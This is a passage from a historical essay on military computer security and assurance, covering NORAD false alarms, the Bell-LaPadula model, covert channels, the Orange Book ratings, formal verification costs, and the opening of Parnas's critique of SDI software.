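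*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that the failures were preventable and attributed them to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD moved testing to a separate $16 million facility. After the 1980 alarms, it changed the format of the line checks, added programs to compare each outgoing message with the data behind it, and installed a display of outgoing messages, which its officers had previously been unable to see. These were sensible repairs to known faults, but they could not rule out new ones. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) noted that false events were still occurring.

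People had caught the errors. In June, officers at the command posts saw that the satellites and radars showed nothing, that the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and that different posts were receiving different figures. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the machines' errors. But the Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same alarm during a crisis, or alongside a Soviet missile test, might have led to a more dangerous response, and that blaming a cheap chip let officials overlook failings in the organisation. The random twos also made the June alarm easy to disbelieve, whereas the November data came from a program written to look like an attack.

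### An authorised order may still be wrong

Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. and reported 250 incoming missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the President when the aide called again to say that other sensors showed no launches. The Archive links this incident to the November alarm, though the hour also fits the 3 June alarm.

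If Carter had believed the warning and ordered retaliation, the order would have been authentic, headquarters would have sent valid codes, and every working lock would have opened. A coded lock checks *authorisation*, meaning that the order comes from somebody entitled to give it. It does this indirectly, by checking a number that only such a person should be able to release. The code contains none of the facts that determine whether the order is wise, such as whether any missiles are coming, or whether it is lawful, such as the target and the likely harm to civilians.

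Officials defended leaving such judgements to people. Brown told Carter that further false alerts were possible, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater argued that warning data would always include unforeseen ambiguities, which trained staff could weigh against other evidence. The requirement that weapons always work when ordered also favours human judgement, because a device that assessed the merits of an order could block a proper one in the few minutes available. American military law also places the duty on people, since service members must obey lawful orders but cannot use obedience as a defence for carrying out a plainly unlawful one.

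The military screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons for reliability and judgement. Whenever anyone has access to a weapon, it requires at least two qualified people to be present, each able to spot an "incorrect or unauthorized" action. It also measures how dependably crews carry out orders. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes a 2020 instruction that defines one such measure as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". On this definition, a crew that refused to act on a valid message because they thought the order unlawful would count as a failure, as would a crew whose radio was broken.

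Only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and no lock or test checks his reasons, so most of the judgement has to come before the order, from him and whoever advises him. Davis (2019) argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that modernisation should put more emphasis on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment of nuclear weapons". The same concern is behind proposed legal limits on AI in nuclear launch.

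## Time-sharing computers: secrecy as the property to prove

In the same decade as permissive action links, which controlled who could arm a weapon, the US military began to need computers that controlled who could read a file. Earlier computers ran one job at a time, so operators could finish the classified work, lock away the tapes and clear the memory before the next job began. *Time-sharing*, which grew partly out of the interactive work on SAGE, made this impossible. A time-sharing computer holds the programs of people at separate terminals in its main memory together and switches rapidly among them. By 1963 MIT had one that served up to 24 users at once.

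Designers of university time-sharing systems mostly had to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a 1967 computing conference that this was not enough for military use, and that programs "must be considered to be hostile". According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, he complained that commercial machines stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory but not from reading outside it. He wanted a few small, well-tested pieces of code to prevent both, and thought that a properly designed system would cost only about 10% more.

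That year, a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a computer that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Pentagon realised it had no policy covering the case. ARPA organised a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), proposed that the computer label users, terminals, files and jobs with the levels the military already used for documents: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A user with Secret clearance could read files at every level except Top Secret. An appendix stated the rules formally. The Pentagon kept the report Confidential until 1975, so few people outside defence could read it.

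Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate from MIT, thought Ware's group had described the problem but offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned a second study from the consultant James Anderson.

### Tiger teams

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that many systems gave some protection against a faulty program, but almost none could withstand a legitimate user who deliberately tried to defeat the controls. The Air Force therefore had to clear every user of a computer for the most sensitive data on it, or buy separate machines. Anderson's panel estimated that this inefficiency cost $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme.

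The evidence came from *tiger teams*, an early name for red teams. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) describes several attacks he took part in and says the teams always found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM computer that held sensitive procurement data, they asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. They also broke into Multics, which MIT had designed with unusual care for security, and added a trap door to the master copy of its manufacturer, Honeywell. The trap door took up fewer than ten of the 100,000 instructions. Honeywell could not find it even after learning how it worked, and sent it to every Multics site. Honeywell's fixes for the flaws the team had reported created a new one, and the team broke in again.

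Schell was arguing for more research money, but his examples were not unusual. *B2 Security Evaluation*, Van Vleck's history of security on Multics, describes a separate test of a Defense Intelligence Agency computer in 1971–72, in which the testers eventually took control of the machine from a distant terminal.

Schell concluded that repairing flaws one at a time would never produce a secure system. A failed attack might only mean that the attackers lacked skill or imagination. He pointed out that the Germans had trusted the Enigma cipher throughout the Second World War because they had no proof that anybody had broken it. In his words, "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security". He wanted an argument that would cover attacks nobody had thought of.

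### The reference monitor and the security kernel

Anderson's panel adopted two of Schell's ideas. A *reference monitor* checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The *security kernel* is the software that carries out those checks. Walker, in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980), gives the three requirements for a kernel: it must check every access, prevent other software from modifying it, and do its job correctly and do nothing else.

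In an ordinary operating system of the time, a mistake almost anywhere could expose a secret file. With a kernel, the rest of the operating system can reach files only through the kernel, as users' programs do. The rest can then be full of mistakes, or even hostile, without breaking the access rules, so engineers need to study only the kernel to prove that the system enforces those rules.

A kernel could also be small. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company set up to work on SAGE, built a demonstration kernel of about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Van Vleck puts the most privileged part of Multics in 1974 at about 44,000 lines of code, plus 10,000 lines in other trusted programs. A project to reduce this produced prototypes that might have halved the privileged part, but they slowed the machine noticeably, and Honeywell never adopted them. A small kernel was also easier to guard,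 because fewer programmers had the chance to plant a trap door in it.

### The Bell-LaPadula model

Engineers needed an exact definition of "secure" before they could prove that a kernel was secure. Schell's division paid for one between 1972 and 1976. *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), by the MITRE researchers Bell and LaPadula, set out the first version of what became the standard definition. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) restates the later version compactly.

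The model has *subjects*, which are users and the programs running for them, and *objects*, such as files. Each object has a level, and each subject has a clearance and a current level, which may be lower than the clearance but never higher. A level consists of a classification and a set of compartments, such as nuclear weapons data. One level *dominates* another, written ≥, if its classification is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. If one level is Secret with the nuclear compartment and another is Top Secret without it, neither dominates the other.

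A subject can *read* an object, *append* to it without seeing its contents, or *write*, which in this model means both seeing and changing it. (It can also execute a program, which counts as neither.) At any moment the system is in a *state*, which records the levels, the accesses now in progress and a table of permissions. A state is secure if every access in progress obeys three rules:

1. **No reading up.** To read or write an object, a subject needs a clearance ≥ the object's level.
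2. **No writing down.** To read, the subject's current level must be ≥ the object's level. To append, the object's level must be ≥ the subject's current level. To write, the two must be equal.
3. **Need to know.** The table of permissions must allow this subject this kind of access to this object.

Bell and LaPadula named the second rule the \*-property, pronounced "star property". Suppose a program is reading file A while changing file B. The rule then gives

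level of B ≥ current level of the program ≥ level of A

so information can move only to a file at the same level or a higher one. Passing it through several programs makes no difference, because the same inequality applies to each.

Their *Basic Security Theorem* gives conditions under which a system stays secure as its state changes. The initial state must be secure, and every step must meet two conditions. The system must grant no new access that breaks a rule, and it must withdraw any existing access that would break a rule after a change of levels or permissions. The proof is by induction, like the one for the door lock. After any step, each access is either new, and so obeys the rules by the first condition, or left over from before, and so obeys them by the second.

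### A Trojan horse

The first rule already applied to paper documents, but the second deals with a danger that paper does not present. The military trusts a cleared officer not to copy a secret into an unclassified letter, but a program running on the officer's behalf may do so without his or her knowledge. Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency, a member of Anderson's panel, introduced the name *Trojan horse* for a program that does a useful job while secretly breaking the security rules.

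Suppose a colonel has Secret clearance and a clerk has none. The computer holds a Secret file, *targets*, and an Unclassified file, *menu*, which belongs to the clerk. The clerk gives everyone permission to change *menu*, then offers the colonel a program that formats documents. Hidden instructions in the program copy whatever the program reads into *menu*. The colonel logs in at Secret and runs the program on *targets*.

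| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk reads *targets* | refused | no reading up |
| Colonel's program reads *targets* | allowed | both are Secret |
| Colonel's program writes the tidied text to *briefing* | allowed | both are Secret |
| Colonel's program appends the text to *menu* | refused | no writing down |
| Clerk reads *menu* | allowed | it contains nothing secret |

Without the second rule, the leak would succeed, because the colonel may read *targets*, the clerk may read *menu*, and the permissions table lets anyone change *menu*. The kernel stops the copying without examining the program or detecting that it is hostile. The rule also inconveniences the colonel, who must log in at Unclassified to add a line to *menu* and cannot open *targets* during that session.

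Schell's team had used the same trick on a real computer, where a program was supposed to keep classified and unclassified jobs apart. The team altered the program to save hidden copies of the classified jobs, which a later unclassified job collected.

### A rule that was already written

The military had written most of the specification for secrecy before computers existed. Its regulations listed the levels, ranked them and set the clearance a reader needed for each. No comparable rules existed for deciding whether an order to launch nuclear weapons was wise. Walker, who ran the Pentagon's computer security programme, thought the choice of secrecy policy "can be readily comprehended" and worried much more about mistakes in the detailed specification and the code.

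The rule was also well suited to proof because it applies to each access separately. A kernel can enforce it by comparing labels, without analyzing a file's contents or the reason for the request, which kept the proof by induction short and the kernel small.

But the rules protect secrets only if the labels are right, which no proof about the kernel can establish. Ware's group had noticed that a weapon's range might be more sensitive than the data a program used to calculate it. The output would then need a higher label than any of the inputs, and someone who knew about weapons would have to choose it. The rules also do not stop a cleared person from memorising a secret and repeating it. They protect only secrecy, so they allow an uncleared program to append nonsense to a Top Secret file.

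Civilians cared about secrecy too. Butler Lampson of Xerox wrote in 1973 about customers of a computer service who wanted to keep their data private, and Anderson noted that IBM had announced plans to spend $40 million on computer security over five years. But on civilian systems the owner of a file usually decided who could read it, whereas the military's rules were mandatory and an owner could not waive them.

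Multics is good evidence that military demand changed what engineers built. ARPA had funded the system without asking for military features, and a 1965 paper by its designers stated that it "does not safeguard against sustained and intelligently conceived espionage". In the 1970s an Air Force computing centre in the Pentagon wanted to keep data at several classification levels on one machine. Honeywell then added labels and the \*-property to Multics and shipped them to every customer, including those with no classified data. The Air Force still relied on these controls cautiously. It installed six Multics machines but put data at several levels on only two, which it used where every user had a clearance.

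### Print queues and file locks

In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel following the model exactly would be "penetration-proof". Engineers who tried to apply the model to real computers had already found two large difficulties.

The \*-property made ordinary printing difficult. A print spooler takes documents from users and places them in queues for the printers. To handle Top Secret documents it must run at Top Secret, and the \*-property then forbids it to put anything in an Unclassified queue. The computer could have a separate spooler and printer for every level, but this would be expensive. MITRE's engineers instead allowed certain *trusted subjects* to break the rule, provided they never mixed data of different levels. Backup programs and network connections needed similar exemptions. The proof about the kernel therefore no longer covered the whole system, and somebody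 also had to prove that each exempted program behaved properly, even under attack.

The other difficulty was *covert channels*, ways of passing information that the model does not represent. Many computers prevent one program from changing a file while another is reading it. Suppose the Trojan horse in the colonel's program uses this to send the clerk a secret one binary digit at a time. Each second, it opens *menu* for reading to send a 1, or leaves it alone to send a 0. Reading an Unclassified file is always permitted. The clerk's program tries to change *menu* every second and records a 1 whenever the attempt is blocked. At this speed, a page of 2,000 characters, with eight digits each, would take about four and a half hours. Nobody has read up or written down, and the theorem remains true, but the secret has passed through the file's lock, which the model does not count as an object.

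Programs can also signal through timing, for instance by keeping the processor busy until a chosen moment. Engineers can close such channels by giving each user a separate copy of whatever they share, but sharing was the reason for buying a time-sharing computer, and the separation slowed it down. In 1976 theorists proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary protection system is safe. It might still be possible to prove particular systems safe, but developers did not manage to remove every channel. A team building a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers aimed to reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths". A slow channel may be acceptable when the secrets fill many pages, but at one digit per second it would leak a 56-digit encryption key in less than a minute.

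### System Z

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged Bell and LaPadula's definition of security. His 1985 paper reversed the \*-property, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files ("e.g., the Washington Post"), and proved that the Basic Security Theorem still held. The theorem's proof by induction works for almost any rule about states. McLean concluded that the theorem gave no reason to think Bell and LaPadula had chosen the right rule.

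In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) went further by describing a system that obeys the original rules. *System Z* starts in a secure state and can take only one kind of step. Whenever anyone asks for access to anything, it lowers every user and file to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants the request. If the clerk asks for *targets*, System Z relabels *targets* as Unclassified and then opens it. No access in the new state breaks a rule, so System Z is secure according to the theorem, although it will show any file to anyone.

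McLean traced the problem to a definition that covered only the system's states and not how it moved from one to the next. He proposed restrictions on changes of level, but was not satisfied with them either. A program could read a secret, keep it in memory, close the file, lower its own current level and then write the secret into an unclassified file, with every state obeying the rules. He suggested that each application might need its own definition of security.

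Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, defended the model as a deliberate simplification, like Newton's account of the planets. He and LaPadula had included three aspects of security and had said in print that there were others. Anyone who disliked System Z could exclude it by adding a principle of *tranquillity*, under which levels never change, or change only when an authorised subject asks. Bell said the model's first version had included this principle. McLean said the 1976 version omitted it and that one of that version's rules violated it. Both statements can be true, because they were citing different documents.

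Bell also argued that a user may want a mass downgrade. He imagined a portable computer for soldiers who observe the enemy from forward positions. If they are about to be captured, the computer overwrites every file and relabels the blank files Unclassified. Bell wrote that many approved systems had such a function.

This example answers the charge that downgrading is always wrong, but it also supports McLean. The downgrade is safe only because the computer overwrites the files first, and Bell acknowledged that the model does not represent the overwriting. A faulty computer that skipped this step and relabelled the real secrets would pass the same proof. Bell was right that the model was never presented as covering all of security, but many of its users thought it covered more than it did, as McLean argued. The Pentagon's 1983 evaluation criteria, for example, called the \*-property sufficient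 to stop Trojan horses from compromising information.

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had proposed a stricter property, *noninterference*, which concerns what users can learn instead of which files they open. A system has this property if nothing that highly cleared users do affects what uncleared users see. The test compares the results of running a sequence of commands with the results of running it again without the highly cleared users' commands. For every possible sequence, uncleared users must see exactly the same results both times. The file lock fails this test because the clerk's attempts to change *menu* succeed or fail depending on what the colonel's program does. System Z fails it too. But the test misses timing signals unless the model includes time. A system also fails if it lets a cleared officer legitimately declassify a document, so engineers again have to write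 exceptions and justify them.

### What the early proof projects finished

The Air Force research that produced the kernel and the model stopped suddenly in 1976. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors doubted whether one service should solve a problem that affected the whole Pentagon. Other agencies continued to fund attempts to prove that real systems followed the model.

SRI International, a research institute in California, began its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. SRI designed a complete operating system rather than a kernel because it thought a kernel tied the design too closely to one security policy. The team wrote a 400-page formal specification and did much of the work on a design proof, which would show that the specification met the security model, but it only started on proving the code. SRI's own 1980 report suggested that PSOS might stand for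 "potentially secure operating system".

The UCLA Secure Unix project at the University of California at Los Angeles tried to verify the low-level code itself of a kernel for running the Unix operating system on a small computer. The developers verified 35 to 40% of the kernel and said they could do the rest with enough resources, but they never finished.

Both were research projects whose methods and tools were used in later projects. The Pentagon drew on the UCLA work and a similar MITRE prototype when it ordered another Unix-compatible system, KSOS, from Ford Aerospace. KSOS reached its first test site in autumn 1980, according to Claytor's *DoD Computer Security Evaluation Center* (1981).

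Autodin II was a much larger commitment. The Pentagon wanted a network that could carry messages of several classifications, and two teams competed to build it. One proposed adding encryption to a network like ARPA's existing Arpanet. The other, led by Western Union, proposed a security kernel and formal verification, and won the contract in late 1976. But the Pentagon's request for proposals had not adequately defined a kernel or said what the formal specification and proof had to contain, and the parties ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification". Autodin II obtained its security certification two and a half years behind schedule. By then officials were also worried about its cost and whether it would survive an attack. In 1982 the Pentagon cancelled it and revived the encryption design it had rejected.

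## The Orange Book: what a government rating for proof achieved

Autodin II was a one-off system for a single buyer. From the late 1970s the Pentagon also worked on a general definition of a secure computer that any manufacturer could build to. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, credits the change in strategy to Stephen Walker, the head of the Pentagon's computer security programme. The government would publish criteria for companies to meet in products they sold to everybody, instead of paying contractors for special systems. A government centre would evaluate the products free of charge and list the ones that passed.

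The National Security Agency (NSA) was the obvious home for the centre, but Walker distrusted its methods. When the NSA bought equipment to protect communications, it told contractors exactly what to build and classified the work. Early in 1980 Walker proposed placing the centre in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe his meeting that August with the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop the plan. Inman then offered to house the centre at the NSA and agreed to run it more openly. Unknown to Walker, Inman had already worked out this compromise with Walker's superior.

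The centre opened in 1981, with Roger Schell as deputy director. A 1982 directive called it "a separate and unique entity within the NSA", but by 1990 the agency had merged the centre's research and evaluations with its own older work on communications. The NSA was therefore judging how well American companies protected their computers and communications while also spying on foreign ones.

### From D to A1

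The centre published its criteria in August 1983 in an orange cover, so people called them the Orange Book. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a standard for all its branches.

Some of the drafters had wanted each product's developer to choose requirements from a menu to suit the intended application. Schaefer, the centre's former chief scientist, recalls in his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that Schell argued for a single ranked scale, because procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but could not compare technical designs. Schell won the argument, and each class included everything required by the one below it.

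| Class | Main addition | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | none (the product failed to reach a higher class) | | |
| C1 | users identify themselves, and can restrict access to their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | a log traces security events to individual users | IBM's RACF | 32 |
| B1 | labels and mandatory secrecy rules for part of the system | Honeywell's GCOS | 28 |
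| B2 | the rules cover the whole system, with a formal model and a search for covert channels | Multics | 6 |
| B3 | a kernel simple enough to analyse, and a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | a Multics redesign that Honeywell never finished | 5 |
| A1 | a formal proof that the specification fits the model | Honeywell's SCOMP | 4 |

The last column is the sum of Lipner's yearly figures, which include some products more than once because their makers submitted new versions. Only four of the 76 evaluations were at A1.

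The drafters removed the examples before publication, so the centre's evaluators had to interpret the wording without them. RACF, an add-on for IBM mainframes, received only C1. Decades later, Lipner recalled that it did not stop a new file from containing data left over from a deleted one, and Schaefer recalled that customers could switch off its log to gain speed. Either fault would have been enough to rule out a higher rating.

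### Why A1 stopped at the design

For an A1 rating, engineers had to prove that the kernel's specification obeyed a security model, normally Bell and LaPadula's, but they could show by less formal means that the program followed the specification. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had proposed two higher levels, one with proofs about the source code and another with analysis of the compiled machine instructions. Drafts of the Orange Book kept a class A2 for code proof until January 1983. Schaefer says the drafters dropped it because nobody could yet meet it and they would have had to rewrite it once somebody could.

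Code proof was slow with the tools of the time, which supports that decision. Engineers had used Gypsy, a verification system from the University of Texas at Austin, to complete a code proof for the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. Judging by that project, a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines a day. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. SCOMP had about 20,000 lines of security-critical code. At that rate, and with 230 working days a year, its code proof would have taken one person 14 to 43 years. DEC's later kernel, with almost 50,000 statements, would have taken 36 to 109 years.

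Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading automated theorem provers, thought that proving only a system's design gave no grounds for trusting the system. In 1985 they objected especially to projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification and proved properties of that specification. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that official standards authorised it.

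Peter Neumann of SRI, who had led work on PSOS, defended design proof. He said that by the time anybody had proved a whole system, the manufacturer would be three or four versions further on. He also thought code proofs were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He saw finding flaws as the main purpose of a proof, and thought it should look for design flaws first.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Neumann asked where limited effort would do the most good, while Boyer and Moore asked what a buyer could conclude from a finished proof. Their worry about separate teams was realistic. On Autodin II, the System Development Corporation's programmers departed from the specification and nobody updated it, so the mathematicians derived their formal specification from the code. A proof about such a specification could still expose a flaw, but it could not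 have guided the design.

The centre also required developers aiming for A1 to use a verification system from its endorsed list, which at first held Gypsy, one from SRI and one from the System Development Corporation. Walker, by then outside government, complained that the centre made the tools' developers convert them to run on Multics just as everyone else was moving to stand-alone machines, and that export controls then restricted who could use them. Mayer and Lu (1989) conceded in the centre's own *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* that the tools were not of production quality. The endorsed version of a tool might not be the best available, but developers who used a newer version still had to submit proofs that an endorsed version could check.

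### SCOMP, Blacker and the VAX kernel

In 1985, SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, became the first system to earn an A1 rating. Honeywell had begun it as a secure front end for Multics. The proof tools were slow and could not handle the complete specification, so engineers did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell gave up further formal work and aimed for B3.

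Blacker was a set of devices for protecting the Defense Data Network, a military computer network. The System Development Corporation started the project in 1984. Having learned from Autodin II, the company taught programmers the formal notation and had the proof team check the design documents and code, which exposed problems early. The team typically wrote and proved each specification about three times before it had the right amount of detail. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. The proof did not cover encryption, an essential part of the product. The developers had considered a model that included encryption, but concluded that A1 did not require one and that such a model was beyond the state of the art.

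Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) came close to an A1 product for its VAX computers. It conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full field tests in late 1989. It kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a restricted laboratory to prevent anyone from planting a trap door. The tests went well and the engineers expected to earn A1, though they never finished the formal specification. DEC cancelled the project in 1990. Steven Lipner, who made that decision as a manager and later wrote the history, said that shipping the product would have left DEC with an unprofitable offering.

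### What the proofs found

The best evidence on whether proof was worth the effort comes from LOCK, a secure computer that the NSA's centre commissioned to meet or exceed A1. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, calculated the labour spent on formal methods from the contractor's audited time records. Honeywell, and then a company spun off from it, spent about $23 million on LOCK between 1987 and 1992. Formal specification and proof added 58% to the labour on the security-critical software. Together with special checks on the encryption, they added 26% to the labour on all the software.

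LOCK's developers proved that its design satisfied a form of noninterference. Smith then counted how many flaws they had found by each method in LOCK's multi-level security, the mechanisms that keep users with different clearances apart.

| Activity | Share of multi-level security flaws found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Writing ordinary system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
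| Proving that the design fits the model | 25% | 8% |
| Matching the specification to the code | 18% | 12% |
| Testing and debugging | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities (the second, third and fourth rows) found 68% of these flaws. The proofs found a quarter of the flaws with 8% of the effort, but nobody could have attempted them without first writing the formal specifications.

These figures are relevant to the dispute over design proof. Formal specification and design proof found half of the flaws, as Neumann would have expected. But comparing the specification with the code found another 18%, and the developers had done that for only part of the system, so the gap that worried Boyer and Moore clearly contained mistakes.

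LOCK was too unreliable for serious use. Its developers turned it into the Standard Mail Guard (SMG), which passes e-mail between Secret and unclassified networks, and tested SMG far more thoroughly. In a 90-day study of SMG, the developers, testers and formal specialists together found about 205 flaws of all kinds. The formal specialists found 39 of these (19%). Only 24 of the total (12%) concerned multi-level security. Smith's summary gives the share that formal methods could have detected as 14%, slightly more than that 12%.

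The 68% and the 14% are shares of different totals, so they don't conflict. The 68% measures how good formal methods were at finding LOCK's multi-level security flaws, the kind they were meant to find, while the 14% measures how common that kind was among all flaws in SMG. On SMG, formal specification and proof found 51% of the multi-level security flaws, or about 12 of 24. That is a good result for those 24, but the 12 were only about 6% of all 205 flaws. Most of the remaining flaws, such as faults that crashed the machine, had nothing to do with the property in the proof.

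The 68% figure probably makes formal methods look more effective than they were. LOCK's managers gave testing a low priority, and when SMG's testers first tried every combination of security levels, they found numerous flaws in the same mechanisms. Smith also does not say how many flaws LOCK's percentages represent.

SMG also exposed a validation problem. It was built to let people on a Secret network send unclassified messages to an unclassified network, which the rule against writing down forbids. The mail software therefore bypassed the mechanism the developers had proved correct. Smith admits that this made the formal analysis irrelevant until later releases, when the developers specified how the guard itself should behave.

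### Banks, balances and crashes

The secrecy rules would allow a bank clerk to raise the balance of his own account, because he would not be reading anything above his clearance or copying anything to a lower level. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney used this kind of fraud to argue that businesses care most about *integrity*, meaning that nobody alters data improperly, and that a system of ranked security levels is not enough to protect it.

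Their alternative came from bookkeeping. Employees may change important records only through approved programs, which keep the books consistent, and no single employee may carry out every step of a transaction. The records must also match the world outside the computer, which no kernel can check. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge web page, explains that a company can count the goods in its warehouse and compare them with its stock list.

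The NSA's centre took the argument seriously enough to co-sponsor a workshop on it that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The Orange Book's classes did not change, however. MITRE had modelled integrity for the Air Force in the 1970s, so the military knew about the problem, but it never gave integrity the same prominence as secrecy. Most civilian buyers had no clearances or classification levels to enforce and were satisfied with the functions of class C2.

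This is fairly strong evidence of the sponsor's influence. Banks had serious security needs and money to spend, but they wanted a different property from the one companies had to prove to earn the Pentagon's highest rating.

The criteria also contained no explicit requirement to keep a system running under attack. Schaefer says that officials from other agencies raised this during the review. The answer was partly that the subject still needed research and partly that popular methods for making computers reliable generally opened covert channels. The Pentagon had paid heavily for reliability in SAGE, but in the Orange Book it accepted some risk to reliability to protect secrecy.

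### Why so few people bought

Schaefer puts much of the blame on the evaluations, which his own centre ran. Its staff treated each decision about an ambiguous phrase as a precedent, and a decision could take weeks or even years. Decisions tended to add requirements, which became known as "criteria creep". Companies could not get firm advice on their designs, and some cancelled products because the hardware had become obsolete. Lipner, who dealt with the evaluators as a vendor, remembers them demanding extensive design documents even for C2 and B1. LOCK's makers never sought a formal rating, because a small company could not risk the cost.

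Export controls made the market smaller. DEC's engineers called the rules for B3 and A1 systems "extremely onerous" and expected them to reduce sales even to close NATO allies. The government had reason to restrict exports, since an adversary's secure computer would be harder to spy on. But it was also asking companies to pay for development out of the commercial sales it was restricting.

American agencies did not buy many either. A Honeywell manager told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which officials then waived or weakened. In one case the Air Force asked for B2 when Multics was the only product with that rating, and a procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive. Many other buyers unnecessarily specified A1 for systems whose users all had clearance for nearly everything on the machine, and one asked for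 class A2, which did not exist. Schaefer could not persuade the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use the products the centre had rated.

Computing had also changed. The Orange Book was written for one large machine with many users, but by 1990 offices were buying personal computers and connecting them in networks. Military organisations could give each classification its own network and carry disks between them, which was awkward but let them use ordinary products. Those who tried the strict secrecy rules often disliked them. Lipner cites a Navy experiment with military e-mail in which a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model was almost unusable.

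These causes reinforced one another. Slow evaluations left products outdated, which gave buyers a reason to ask for waivers, and waivers left fewer customers to share the cost of the next evaluation. Weak demand still looks like the most important cause, because companies did complete evaluations at C2, where the government required its agencies to buy. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies had completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and completed another 20 by 1998. The evaluators were just as exasperating at C2, but a company that wanted to sell operating systems to the government had little choice. The comparison is imperfect because C2 asked for features close to what companies already sold, whereas A1 meant designing a separate product. Even so, companies responded much more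 to purchasing requirements than to the government's stated preferences.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it diverted researchers into mandatory security and formal models that customers did not want. Schaefer still defends the ranked classes and regrets that almost nothing on the market later matched a B2 Multics. Both accounts are consistent with the flaw studies, which suggest that the formal methods worked on the property they addressed.

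### The Common Criteria

European governments thought the ranked scale was a mistake. It tied the number of security functions to the strength of the evidence, so a simple device with a thorough proof could not get a high rating. Systems aiming for A1 had to be large, which made them harder to verify. The international Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s, largely separated the choice of functions from the strength of evidence. Buyers could ask for strong evidence about a few functions, though Walker predicted that people would "get hurt real bad" by picking whatever they wanted.

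Evaluators under the new scheme continued to demand extensive design documents. From the late 1990s independent researchers were finding security holes in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than others. Nearly all the evaluated products had low ratings, so their failures provide little evidence about A1. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme decided that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and limited itself to testing specified features. By then the Pentagon was paying for code proofs again, through a DARPA programme to protect drones from hackers.

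## Missile defence: software that could not be tested in use

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), proposed to shoot down Soviet missiles with weapons in orbit and on the ground. Its software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the shot had worked. It would have very little time to do this, because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the final chance to hit them may last 40 seconds.

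In 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI appointed a panel to study the computing, and one of its members, David Parnas, soon resigned. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 aircraft and was still a Navy consultant.

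### Parnas's argument

Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources. Most of his essays support the slightly different claim that, whatever the programmers produced, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

Parnas began with the difference between software and other engineering. A beam that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 99, so engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. In a program, a tiny change in the input can lead to instructions that nobody has examined. Computer hardware has the same problem in principle, but it consists of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely. Software lacks this repetition, so programmers make it reliable by using it, finding errors and correcting them. Parnas argued that SDI would not allow this process.

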